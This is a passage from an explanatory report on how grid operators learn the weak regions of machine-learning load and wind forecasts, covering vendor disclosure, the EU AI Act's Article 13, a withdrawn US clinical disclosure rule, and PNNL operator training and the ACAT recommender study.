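Some weak regions appear only after a model is in use, because the inputs change. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but their relationship to the outcome does not. Record cold can be an example, if the relationship between temperature and load stays the same. The 2020 lockdowns, by contrast, changed the relationship between inputs and load. *You’d Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) examines how people rely on models under covariate shift.

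More recent work has examined whether a model's own confidence can help people learn its weak regions. Meyers, Murry and colleagues explain in *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) that a standard image classifier tends to report high confidence even on images unlike its training data. Engineers can reduce this by also training the model on some unfamiliar images. In their study, 130 people checked a classifier of cats and dogs. Those who checked the better-calibrated version were far more likely to write that it was accurate when it was confident. However, all the images were of cats and dogs, so the study did not test unfamiliar inputs.

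Harris, Capiola and colleagues did so the same year in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*. Their 130 participants had 18 seconds to correct the five wrong labels on a screen of 15 animal pictures. Half the participants saw errors on cats and dogs, and the others saw errors on animals such as squirrels, which the model had never learned to label. A yellow border marked every error as a low-confidence answer.

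People who saw errors on unfamiliar animals felt they better understood how the model worked (p = 0.039), but they corrected fewer errors, even when the model flagged every mistake. They also decided faster and were no more willing to rely on the model. It is unclear why they corrected fewer errors, but a squirrel labelled "cat" may make the model's limits so obvious that people stop looking closely.

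This area of research is still young. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Outline for a wind forecast

Engineers who find a weak region in a wind-forecasting model should first try to fix it. Cabrera and colleagues point out that this isn't always possible, because fixing one group of cases can create errors in another, and the data needed may be scarce. When the model can't be fixed, operators need to know about the weak region.

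Suppose a grid company wants to find the weak regions of a six-hour-ahead wind power forecast. For each hour of the past three years, it would collect the forecast, the actual wind output, and everything operators could see when the forecast appeared. That might include the predicted wind speed, direction and temperature, the change in output over the last few hours, and how much different vendors' forecasts disagreed. The company would have to leave out wind speeds measured later, or the software might find groups of hours that nobody could have recognised in time. It would also remove the hours when operators ordered wind farms to cut their output, since the forecast would look too high even if it was right about the wind.

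These inputs are already meaningful numbers, so the company would not need an embedding, and the groups would be easier to describe. It would still need a record of what operators do, and control rooms may not log the estimates operators make without the forecast. To create that record, ten operators could replay a sample of past hours, first estimating the output from the weather alone and then deciding whether to use the forecast.

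Here are two groups that such a search might find, with invented figures:

| | Predicted wind above 22 m/s | Steady light wind at night |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in the data | 120 | 1,000 |
| Forecast's average miss | 500 MW | 60 MW |
| Operators' own average miss | 300 MW | 150 MW |
| Common mistake | Using the forecast | Overriding the forecast |
| Hours with that mistake | 90 | 400 |
| Gain from the right instruction | 90 × 200 = 18,000 MWh | 400 × 90 = 36,000 MWh |

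In very strong wind, turbines shut down to prevent damage, so output can collapse while the forecast stays high. Yet the search would rank the light-wind group first, because its many small errors add up to more than a few large ones. A 500 MW error in a storm could be dangerous, while a 150 MW error on a calm night mostly wastes money. If the company counted each megawatt of error in the strong-wind group three times, that group's gain would be 54,000 and it would rank first. Engineers and operators should set this weight together before the search begins.

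A language model might describe the strong-wind group as "windy periods, often in winter". That would be accurate but of little use, because it covers hundreds of hours when the forecast was good. Here is a more usable description:

"If the predicted wind speed is above 22 m/s at the western farms, output will probably be about 500 MW below the forecast, because turbines may shut down. You can estimate output yourself from the farms that the storm has already reached. This guidance is based on 120 hours in nine storms."

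An operator can check the 22 m/s threshold before acting on the forecast. The description also gives the direction and size of the error and an action to take. Forecasts for hours in the same storm tend to go wrong together, so the 120 hours from nine storms are closer to nine independent cases. For the same reason, the company should test the description on whole storms that it left out of the search.

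Operators sometimes need an option besides using or ignoring the forecast. If both the forecast and the operator tend to miss by 500 MW as a front passes, the operator should keep more generation ready. Mozannar and colleagues allow in principle for a third choice, in which the person combines their own judgment with the AI's, but leave it for later work. A course for operators would need to cover it.

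### Conditions nobody has recorded

The method can find a weak region only where the forecast has already failed and someone has kept the data. It can miss rare events even when they are on record. With three years of hourly data, a minimum region size of 1 percent would be about 260 hours, so the two days of Winter Storm Elliott could not form a region of their own. A lower minimum would allow such a region, but its rule would describe one storm and might not fit the next.

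No setting helps with weather that does not appear in the data. In the 2021 experiment with Wikipedia passages, the lessons covered nine of 11 topics. When workers who had taken the lessons left questions to the AI, it scored 51.4 on the taught topics and 43.0 on the other two. Few questions came from the untaught topics, so the difference could be due to chance, but there is no reason to expect lessons on some topics to show workers where the AI fails on others.

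At Fort Sill, explaining an aid's errors made people rely on it more. Cabrera and colleagues report a similar effect, in which people tended to rely more on the AI for items without a warning when other items had one. This evidence is weak, because accuracy on the items without a warning did not differ significantly between people who saw warnings on other items and people who saw none. If the effect holds for operators, a list of weak regions could make the conditions missing from the list more dangerous.

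Refitting the model can also make the list out of date. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that an update can make a model more accurate but still worsen people's decisions with it, if the new errors occur where people had learned to trust the model. A company that refits its wind-forecasting model each year would have to repeat the search and tell operators which descriptions no longer hold.

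Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object more broadly to trust calibration. They argue that it assumes a known, stable standard of correctness and a complete list of possible situations, which many real decisions lack. Their argument is philosophical, and they illustrate it with a lost hiker but report no experiment. The objection about correctness has little force for a wind forecast, because meters show the actual output within hours. It does apply to deciding how much generation to keep ready, because that decision has no single correct answer. The objection about the list of situations applies to the forecast too, since nobody can list every kind of weather in advance.

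Operators need the same kind of check for conditions outside the training data as for record cold. For wind, the check could compare the predicted speed and the hourly change in output with the most extreme values in that data.

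## What vendors disclose about the limits of their tools

An operator can compare a predicted wind speed with the highest speed in the training data only if someone has told the control room what that speed was. PJM fits its own load models, so its forecasting team could look up the coldest day in their data. A company that buys a forecast has to get this kind of information from the vendor.

### What an instructor needs from a vendor

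An instructor needs six kinds of information to teach the limits of a purchased tool. The table gives them for an invented load-forecasting tool, which its vendor fitted to data from July 2022 to June 2025 and tested on the following year. The middle column has wording that may be true but gives an instructor nothing to teach.

| What the instructor needs | Wording of little use | Wording an instructor can use |
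|---|---|---|
| Period and weather range of the training data | "Several years of historical data" | July 2022 to June 2025; daily average temperatures from −9 to 31 °C; no holiday colder than −2 °C |
| Required inputs | "Weather and load data" | Hourly temperature from 12 stations; live load every five minutes |
| Behaviour when inputs are missing | "Robust to data gaps" | Repeats the last reading for two hours, then uses the monthly average and marks the forecast on the screen |
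| Accuracy by condition | "98 percent accurate" | Average miss of 1.6% on 355 ordinary days and 5.8% on the ten coldest; too low on nine of those ten |
| Known failures | "Results may vary in unusual conditions" | Too low for about three hours after a cold front passes |
| Version changes | "Regularly updated" | Refitted every July; the last refit raised the average miss on the ten coldest days from 5.1% to 5.8% |

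A vendor that wants to keep its training data confidential can still name the dates the data covers, which reveals very little. An instructor who knows the dates can look up the coldest and hottest days of the period in public weather records, and can check those records against a calendar to see whether any holiday was very cold.

The accuracy figures need to include the direction of the error, because operators act differently on a forecast that tends to be low than on one that errs in both directions. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the forecast would be too low on at least nine of the ten coldest days only about 1% of the time. Several of those days probably fell in the same cold spell, so the evidence of a low bias is weaker than this suggests, but it is still strong enough to teach.

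### How little an average reveals

Suppose a vendor gives only one figure, an average miss of 2 percent over a year. If a share p of the days are extreme, the average E combines the miss on extreme days, Eₛ, with the miss on ordinary days, Eₙ:

E = p × Eₛ + (1 − p) × Eₙ

Because the error on ordinary days can't be negative, the error on extreme days can be as large as the average error divided by the fraction of days that are extreme. With an average error of 2 percent and ten extreme days in 365, that limit is 73 percent. No working forecast is that bad, but the vendor's average doesn't rule it out.

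If the vendor adds that the average miss on ordinary days is 1.7 percent, an instructor can solve the equation for Eₛ, the miss on extreme days, and get about 12.7 percent. This result is very sensitive to rounding. If the vendor rounded both figures to one decimal place, Eₛ could be anywhere from about 9 to 16 percent. The vendor has the daily errors, so it can state Eₛ directly.

An average can also hide what an update does. Take the load forecast from the first section that missed badly on ten days a year, and suppose those were the coldest days and its vendor releases a new version:

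| Average miss | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 355 ordinary days | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Ten coldest days | 12% | 16% |
| Whole year | 1.98% | 1.80% |

The vendor can truthfully announce that the new version is more accurate overall, but on a cold day with a 12,000 MW peak, the typical miss has grown from 1,440 MW to 1,920 MW. An operator who has learned to expect the old shortfall would now be 480 MW short. Bansal and colleagues found the same kind of problem with updates, and the instructor can prevent it only if told about the new version before winter.

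### What public documents contain

Grid operators and researchers publish part of the information about their tools' limits. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental weather centre, comes closest to publishing all of it. It provides a model card, a short standard description, for its machine-learning weather model AIFS. The card for the version released in early 2025 describes the training data, which start in 1979, and compares the model's accuracy with that of ECMWF's physics-based model. It also lists two weaknesses, which are that the model blurs detail at longer range and makes some tropical cyclones too weak. A load forecaster on the Gulf coast could use the information about cyclones directly.

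The table compares seven sources with the instructor's list. Where it shows a dash, the information may be in another document or in a contract, so the organisation is not necessarily keeping it secret.

| Source and tool | Training data | Inputs | Missing inputs | Accuracy by condition | Known failures | Version changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, load | Three years | Listed | – | Which models suit which weather | Review of Winter Storm Elliott | – |
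| MISO, load and renewables | – | Listed for load | Switches wind and solar vendors | Effect of a one-degree temperature error | Rapid load growth | – |
| ISO New England, load | – | – | – | Monthly error against a goal | Rooftop solar, COVID-19 | – |
| National Grid ESO, load | – | – | – | Monthly error against a benchmark | – | – |
| Obst and colleagues, French load | January 2012 to August 2019 | Listed | – | Before and during lockdown | Too high in lockdown | Several methods of updating compared |
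| Viebahn and colleagues, GridOptions | None (not a machine-learning tool) | Next-day forecasts | – | – | Ignores the angle across an open coupler | Monthly update of the plans planned |
| ECMWF, AIFS | From 1979 | Listed | – | By region, height and range | Blurred detail, weak cyclones | Numbered versions |

The column on missing inputs has the fewest entries, although customers would find this information hard to work out from the forecast. Monthly errors are the most common entry for accuracy, but they are a poor guide to how a tool performs in specific conditions such as extreme cold, because a cold month may contain three record days and 28 ordinary ones.

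None of the seven is a commercial vendor. PJM and MISO buy some of their forecasts, but a grid operator can explain how it chooses between purchased forecasts without knowing how the vendors made them. Commercial vendors have a reason to say less in public, since competitors could use a list of a product's failures to sell against it. They may tell customers much more under a contract or a confidentiality agreement. The public record therefore can't settle how much vendors disclose, but it is all that an instructor at a company still choosing a tool, or a researcher comparing tools, can check.

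Some publications describe experience with machine learning in general. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper for an industry symposium, lists five things a company needs to deploy and sustain AI, and four lessons from PJM's own experiments. ERCOT's 2025 white paper lists two machine-learning tools that ERCOT already uses, one to forecast the charge in batteries and the demand of large flexible loads, and the other to look for unusual market prices. These publications help a manager decide whether to adopt such tools, but an instructor has to teach the limits of the specific tool that operators use.

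### What NERC asks of vendors

NERC's 2024 white paper on machine learning in control rooms asks vendors to disclose defects, state their tools' limits clearly, and make the tools warn users when inputs fall outside the familiar range. It also found that some users did not know their tool used machine learning.

That finding affects the other requests, because someone who believes that engineers wrote a tool's rules by hand has no reason to ask about training data and may take a vendor's silence about it as normal. Machine learning can also enter a control room inside another product. A company may calculate load with a simple formula its own staff wrote, while the vendor of its temperature forecast has switched to a machine-learning weather model. The formula hasn't changed, but the forecast may now fail in a new way on record days. Vendors should therefore begin their disclosures by stating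 which parts of the product were fitted to data.

Grid companies already learn from software faults at other companies through NERC's published lessons on failed state estimators. A defect in a forecast is harder to recognise and report than a crash, because the software is working as designed when it forecasts too little load in record cold. Before sharing such errors, vendors and customers would have to agree on what counts as a defect, such as an error of more than 5 percent on a daily peak.

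A warning about unfamiliar inputs is useful only if it is rare. Suppose a forecast uses 20 inputs, and the software warns whenever any of them falls outside the range that held 99 percent of its past values. If the inputs vary independently, at least one will trigger a warning on

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent of days

or about 66 days a year. Operators would soon stop reading it. The software could instead warn only when an input is higher or lower than on any day in the training data. For one input and n past days, the chance of this on a new day is about 2/(n + 1), if the weather is not changing over the years. Three years of data give a chance of about 0.18 percent. With 20 inputs, the warning would appear about 13 days a year, and for temperature alone it would appear less than once a year. Real inputs move together, which lowers the first two figures, but the comparison still favours a warning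 based on the two or three inputs that matter most.

Checking the inputs one at a time also misses unusual combinations. The training data for the invented forecast at the start of this section included temperatures down to −9 °C and several holidays, but no holiday colder than −2 °C. A holiday at −6 °C would therefore pass both checks. A better check would count the past days of the same type with a temperature within, for example, two degrees of tomorrow's. An operator can act on the message "No similar days in the training data" without knowing statistics.

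Even a good warning of this kind would miss a changed relationship or a frozen sensor, and operators could then be reassured by its silence, much as FirstEnergy's operators were when their alarms failed in 2003. A vendor that adds such a warning should say which failures the warning can't detect.

### What a company can find out for itself

A grid company that has saved every forecast as issued can measure accuracy itself, without waiting for its vendor. It can compare each forecast with the actual load or output and calculate the accuracy for cold days, windy days and holidays. To do this properly, it needs the dates of version changes, because five winters of errors may come from three different models. Many companies would also have to start saving forecasts now, because software that overwrites a forecast every 15 minutes leaves no record of what the operator saw.

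ERCOT describes several techniques for explaining a machine-learning model using only its inputs and outputs. One kind of plot shows how the output changes as a single input changes, and another technique finds the change in the inputs that would have produced a different answer. ERCOT presents these techniques as a way to help experts who hesitate to trust a model whose inner workings they can't see. An instructor could use the same approach to look for the limits of a model's training data.

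In an invented example, an instructor has a test copy of a load forecast. She keeps the hour, the day and the other inputs fixed and changes only the temperature:

| Temperature entered (°C) | Load forecast (MW) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 |
| −4 | 8,400 |
| −8 | 8,800 |
| −12 | 8,800 |
| −16 | 8,800 |

The load of a town with electric heating keeps rising below −8 °C, so the flat section probably marks where the training data ran out. The instructor can teach operators to expect the forecast to be too low in colder weather, even if the vendor didn't supply a temperature range. She can also blank out one input at a time and record how far the forecast moves and whether anything on the screen changes.

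These tests can expose the ceiling on a tree-based model's forecasts, but a neural network has no such ceiling, and its plot might look fine even if its forecasts are wrong. Changing one input at a time can also create a day that could never happen, such as a bitterly cold one after a week of summer load, and the model's forecast for that day means little. Many vendors collect the weather data themselves and deliver only a finished forecast, so the customer has no inputs to change and has only its record of past forecast errors and whatever the vendor chooses to disclose.

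### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some vendors to supply much of this information. Article 13, in the text adopted in 2024, covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to give instructions for use to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 13 transparency high-risk AI*, an unsigned online guide, explains that the provider must also design the system so that deployers can interpret its output. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks up the Act with this year's amendments, includes its "obligations for operators" of high-risk systems. In the Act, "operators" means companies that supply or use AI, rather than people at a control desk.

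Under Article 13, the instructions must cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. These duties match accuracy by condition and known failures on the instructor's list. The instructions must also describe changes that the provider has planned in advance, along with maintenance such as software updates, which partly meets the need for news about versions. The article requires details about inputs and training data only "when appropriate", so a vendor could argue that an instructor does not need the coldest temperature in the data. The article does not mention missing inputs, though a thorough account of the circumstances that reduce accuracy would include them.

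Whether a grid tool is high-risk depends on what it does. Mayer Brown (2026) lists critical infrastructure among the uses subject to the high-risk duties, but in that category Annex III of the Act covers only AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating the supply of electricity and some other services. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. For critical infrastructure, an introductory passage describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to work.

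A tool that disconnects an overloaded line by itself would probably qualify, but a forecast of tomorrow's electricity prices would not. A load forecast is harder to classify. Its failure can contribute to a shortage, and a blackout in severe cold endangers people, which fits the definition in the Act's main text. But the forecast protects nothing directly, and operators decide how to act on it, so a vendor could fairly argue that it is an ordinary planning aid. Switching assistants such as GridOptions fall somewhere in between. They help keep lines within their limits, which sounds like protection, but an operator decides whether to carry out the plan.

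The Act also exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. Forecast vendors might rely on that exemption even if the definition covered their tools. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on high-risk systems, according to DAC Beachcroft.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) identifies that law as Regulation 2026/1744 of July 8. According to DAC Beachcroft, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Grid tools that count as high-risk because of their role in electricity supply belong to Annex III. Mayer Brown says the delay allows time to put the technical standards and support measures in place.

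Tools already in control rooms may stay outside the rules for longer. The 2024 text covered systems in use before the original starting date only if their design changed significantly afterwards. If the same rule applies with the new dates, a load-forecasting tool installed in 2026 could run for years without instructions for use, and it would be unclear whether refitting it to new data each year counted as a significant change. Grid companies that build their own tools would have to write instructions for themselves, which would give their instructors a document to work from.

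### What US rules require

NERC's mandatory standards bind the companies that own, operate or use the grid, so a software vendor has no duties under them. The two closest to this subject, PER-005 on operator training and TOP-010 on real-time data and analysis, do not require a company to obtain a description of a forecast's limits. The requests to vendors in NERC's white paper are voluntary.

NERC's cybersecurity standard CIP-013 affects vendors indirectly by requiring grid companies to have a plan for managing risk when they buy products for their more important control systems. The plan must address how vendors will disclose known security vulnerabilities. NERC could require a similar plan for forecasts and advisory tools, covering the conditions in which they are known to err. Its effect would depend on bargaining power. CIP-013 doesn't set contract terms, and a small utility may have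 to accept whatever a large supplier offers. Several utilities that buy the same forecast could request this information together.

### The disclosure rule for clinical software

US regulators require some health software vendors to disclose the limits of their predictive tools, but that requirement is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software that hospitals and doctors use for patient records. Under ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), certified software that includes a predictive tool must give selected users plain-language descriptions of its intended use, known limitations, criteria for including or excluding training data, the relevance of those data to the place of use, tests on outside data, and how often the developer updates it. The rule calls these facts "source attributes", and ONC's *DSI Benefits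 for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to ask their managers and developers to "show me the source attributes!" National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that ONC published a final rule removing the requirement on October 28, 2026. The change takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement (TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026)), and other commenters objected that hospitals would now have to vet the tools themselves. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) says ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

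ONC's reason matters to anyone who wants a similar rule for grid tools. According to National Law Review, ONC relied on reports from developers that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Its earlier proposal had cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit (Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*). Developers bear the cost of the disclosures, so they are not neutral, but their claim is plausible because a doctor with a patient in the room has little time to read about training data.

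An operator at three in the morning has no more time to read than the doctor. A grid company could give the vendor's full description to an instructor, who would read it once, identify the few conditions that matter, and put a short rule on the operator's desk, like the printed card in the FAA's rerouting experiment. A better test of the disclosure's value would then be whether the instructor could have written the rule without it, rather than how many operators read it.

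Contracts for grid tools could usefully copy the clinical rule's requirement that software indicate when certain information, including tests on outside data and the schedule for updates, is not available. A vendor that had never tested its load forecast below −9 °C would then have to say so in writing, and the instructor would know that the tests had not been run, rather than just left out of the documentation.

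## What operators are taught now: NERC's advice and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory course

A vendor's account of a tool's limits helps operators only after an instructor has turned it into a lesson, and operators seem to need such lessons. NERC's 2024 white paper on machine learning in control rooms includes a survey in which about 22 of 47 respondents (47 percent) disagreed, wholly or partly, that they would know when a tool was giving a bad answer.

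The figure is rough. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 33 to 61 percent, and people who answer a survey about machine learning may differ from those who ignore it. The question also measures confidence rather than skill. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators would probably have said they'd notice a failed alarm system, but they took more than 90 minutes to suspect theirs. A survey could measure skill better by showing people ten past forecasts and asking which ones they would have doubted.

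### NERC's advice and what has followed

The white paper asks operators whether they could manage if the tool failed now. This is in effect advice on training, because few people can answer honestly without having tried. Operators should run some simulated shifts without the tool, using whatever fallback they would have in a real failure. That practice prepares them for a tool that has crashed, but not for one that is still running and giving wrong results.

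The training standard, PER-005-2, gives instructors a way to fill that gap because its systematic approach bases lessons on an analysis of operators' tasks. An analysis that lists only "use the wind forecast" may not cover when the forecast fails. If the instructor adds a separate task, "recognise an hour in which the wind forecast is unreliable", the company has to design a lesson for it and evaluate the result.

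NERC's more recent guidance deals with the load operators face rather than the tools they use. In May 2026 a NERC working group published a voluntary guideline on data centres and other large loads, according to Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*. Such loads can change quickly, drop suddenly or oscillate, which can make it harder for operators to respond in real time. An instructor could use the guideline to explain why a load forecast is wrong in a district with a new data centre, but it does not cover the forecast itself.

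A newer project, EPRI's SAFERai.power, is meant to help utilities decide whether an AI tool is ready for use in operations (T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*). Its founding members include NERC, MISO and PJM. It will produce a list of failure modes, an open-source toolkit for assessing risks, and templates for vendors and utilities to document a tool's risks. The project is aimed at the people who approve tools, but a completed template could give an instructor much of the information that vendors' public documents lack.

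As of August 2026, no state utility commission had addressed the use of AI in utility operations, and only Arizona's had opened a formal examination, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). According to the article, it is also unsettled whether a company faces the same penalties for a reliability violation when an AI tool, rather than a person, drove the decision.

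### The laboratory's AI literacy training

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre in Washington State, has a replica of a utility control room with 16 operator consoles. Its staff use the room to study operators and to train them, and utilities that take part earn credit hours towards their operators' NERC certification. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, describes the work in slides from April. (EIOC is the replica's name, the Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center.)

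One part is AI literacy training, which aims to explain the risks and benefits of AI to professionals without a technical background. Example modules cover the fundamentals of AI and how to evaluate a model's performance, data quality and robustness (how well it keeps working when conditions change). An instructor could illustrate performance with a yearly average that hides ten bad days, data quality with a sensor whose reading has frozen, and robustness with record cold.

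The training can be general or specific to one tool. Fallon gives an example of the second kind, in which trainees study a sample of a model's training data. They compare cases the model classified correctly with cases it got wrong, sort them, and write notes on what distinguishes the two. The material includes false positives (cases where the model reported something that wasn't there), typical examples, and "near neighbors", which are cases that closely resemble one another.

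Suppose a tool reads voltage measurements and reports when a line has short-circuited. An instructor prints 24 past cases on cards, 12 of them false positives. A trainee who sorts the cards may notice that nine of the 12 happened just after someone switched on a capacitor bank, a device that raises voltage. The instructor then pairs one of these with a near neighbour, a real short circuit with an almost identical dip in voltage and no switching. The next time the tool reports a short circuit, the trainee can check the switching log to see whether a capacitor bank had just been switched on.

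The exercise has trainees find the pattern themselves, which may help them remember it. The model will look too accurate on its own training data, so the instructor should have trainees sort cases it had not seen, and look at the training data to learn what range of conditions it covers.

The pack of cards also contains a higher share of errors than the tool makes in use. If the tool is wrong in 3 percent of cases, the instructor has to go through about 400 cases to find 12 errors. Trainees who see half the cards marked wrong may conclude that the tool is useless, so they need to hear the true error rate before they start sorting.

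Some trainees will find the wrong pattern. In Mozannar and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia passages, only half of the workers who were taught wrote a correct rule. The instructor should let trainees look for the pattern themselves, then tell everyone the correct one.

Fallon reports no results for the AI literacy training, neither test scores nor changes in how operators use a tool. The evidence for it is therefore indirect and comes from experiments by Mozannar and colleagues, where lessons built from similar material helped on one task but not on another.

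### The critical-thinking course

In separate work, PNNL's researchers tested operators more closely during an earlier course with four utilities. The trainer paused the simulation to ask operators what had changed, what state the grid was in, and what they expected to happen next, then rated their answers from 1 to 5. The researchers found that these ratings missed much of what operators were thinking, because operators moved quickly from describing the situation to planning what to do. This is another reason why a rule about a forecast should include an action.

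Operators in that course also struggled to manage alarms, especially when they rotated between desks. As one remedy, the researchers suggest linking help files to the alarms. A company could similarly link a forecast display to a page on that forecast's limits.

The current course teaches critical thinking over 12 hours. Operators begin with a refresher and an unguided simulator exercise, which shows what they can do before any teaching. They then take lessons on assessing a situation, drawing conclusions and deciding what to do, with simulator exercises and debriefs, and finish with a case study. Assessors check whether an operator found all the relevant information, drew the right conclusion from it, and could name the assumptions behind that conclusion. In 2003, an operator at MISO failed to do the last of these and was wrongly sure that the Stuart–Atlanta line was in service.

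The researchers also plan to log which displays an operator opens after an event, such as a generator trip, and compare them with the best sequence. They use two scores:

content accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

order accuracy = L / K

TP is the number of steps that appear in both the operator's sequence and the baseline, FP is the number of extra steps the operator took, and FN is the number of baseline steps the operator missed. K is equal to TP. L is the length of the longest series of steps that come in the same order in both sequences, even if other steps come between them.

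In an invented example, the baseline after a generator trip has five steps and the operator takes six:

| Position | Baseline | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alarm summary | Alarm summary |
| 2 | Generation control | Network diagram |
| 3 | Reserves | Weather map |
| 4 | Network diagram | Generation control |
| 5 | Contingency analysis | Voltage trends |
| 6 | – | Reserves |

The two sequences share four steps. The operator added the weather map and the voltage trends and left out the contingency analysis, so the content accuracy is 4/(4 + 2 + 1) = 4/7, or about 57 percent. Three of the four shared steps, the alarm summary, generation control and reserves, come in the same order in both columns. The network diagram came too early, so the order accuracy is 3/4, or 75 percent.

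The order score is less impressive than it looks, because an operator who opened the four displays at random would score 75 percent or more about 42 percent of the time (in ten of the 24 possible orders). An operator who opened only the alarm summary would score 100 percent for order. The score becomes informative with longer sequences or when averaged over many events.

Content accuracy can rank operators wrongly because it penalizes opening an unnecessary display as much as skipping a required one. An operator who skips the contingency analysis but opens the other four required displays scores 4/5, or 80 percent. An operator who opens all five and also looks at the weather map and the voltage trends scores 5/7, or 71 percent, though most instructors would prefer the second operator. Counting each missed display two or three times would fix this.

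Both scores also need a starting time. A generator trip provides one, but a load forecast that drifts away from the meter readings over an afternoon does not. To score operators on a forecast failure, the instructor would have to choose one, such as the first half-hour in which the error was large enough to notice.

### The study of a contingency recommender

PNNL has also studied how people use machine-learning advice in the control room. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance for Power Grid* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of ACAT, a prototype that recommends fixes for the problems that contingency analysis finds. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes the same experiment at greater length.

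The study had one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and had experience of real-time operation. The researchers used a single person partly because of the time involved and partly because of COVID-19 precautions. The study was a trial of the method and can't show how operators in general respond to such a tool.

ACAT's neural network learned from simulated outages of lines and transformers on one model of a grid with a fixed topology, so an unusual arrangement of that grid would have been outside its operating envelope. The experiment used a standard test grid with 118 busbars. Over three part-days, the engineer worked through seven scenarios, three easy, three of medium difficulty and one hard. He did each scenario twice, on different days, once with ACAT's recommendation on a large screen and once without it. He always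 had a paper operations manual at hand. In each trial, he had about ten minutes of work to find the threatened violation, choose a remedy and carry it out in the simulator.

ACAT made no significant difference to his performance. He was slightly faster and took slightly fewer actions without it. The researchers say this was partly because he often disregarded its recommendations, preferring the manual and his own experience.

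His heart rate suggests that ACAT may have increased his workload. The time between heartbeats varies less when a person is thinking hard, and in three scenarios all the evidence indicated a higher workload with ACAT. Some measures also indicated a higher workload in a fourth scenario, while the evidence indicated a lower workload in one and was mixed in another. The researchers left out the seventh because he solved it from memory too quickly to give enough data.

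In most scenarios he trusted ACAT less than the operating procedures. On a scale from 1 to 5, his average ratings of ACAT on the components of trust ranged from 1.7 to 2.3. One reason was that ACAT identified places by busbar number, whereas operators know substations by name, so he would have had to translate each recommendation before using it. Another was that some recommendations departed from normal practice.

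The manual also gave him the questions that lead to each action, which ACAT's list did not. In one example from the longer account, the loss of a line would let the voltage at a substation collapse to 80 percent of normal. The operator asks whether there are capacitors nearby (no), then whether there is a generator (one, switched off, so start it), then whether the voltage is still too low (yes, so cut some load). Anyone can check each answer on the screen. A person who receives only the final actions has to reconstruct these questions to check the actions, which may explain some of the extra work.

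The engineer's low trust was not necessarily a mistake. The researchers studied his response to the recommendations but did not measure how often those recommendations were right, though they found that ACAT favoured actions that didn't match operating procedures. Without accuracy figures for each kind of scenario, the study can't show whether his trust was well calibrated or too low.

He also said that he hadn't seen enough of ACAT to judge its reliability, even after a familiarisation session. More sessions would not have helped much. A tool that is right seven times in a row could still have a failure rate of about one in three, because a tool that fails that often has about a 5 percent chance of seven straight successes. Trainees can learn to use the screen through practice, but they need a record of many past cases to learn the failure rate.

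The experiment was part of PNNL's *Black Lightning* project, which also looked at ways to limit the damage that errors do to trust. PNNL expects its measurements of trust to help it design training. For ACAT, that training might have started with the fixed topology and a table of how often the recommendations worked for each type of outage.

### What other courses and companies advise

Control room staff need different lessons depending on their jobs. *Building an AI-Ready Workforce*, by Brayfindley and Fallon, makes this argument for security staff, and it applies well to control rooms. People who only use a tool's results should practise on specific failures that could occur in their own work. Those who work with the tool directly, and check its output as it comes, should learn the signs of failure by working with its inputs, outputs and developers. People who choose products need to know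 how to evaluate a model.

At ISO New England, a dedicated forecaster works with the model directly, and the operator uses the resulting forecast. PJM's dispatchers adjust the forecast themselves during their shift, so they would need the fuller training. Whoever chooses the next forecast vendor has to evaluate products, and at a small utility that person may also be the instructor.

Some of the available teaching is for other professions. Ezekiel Enterprises' *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* is a five-hour distance course that gives licensed engineers an overview of the technology, which is unlikely to teach an operator when a forecast will be wrong. NAES, a company that runs power stations, sets a more useful standard for plant operators. It says they should know when an AI system is producing unreliable results, how to check its output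 against other sensors or operating information, and how to continue operating. Grid operators could use the same standard with little change, but someone still has to work out when each tool is unreliable.

### A sample lesson on a wind forecast

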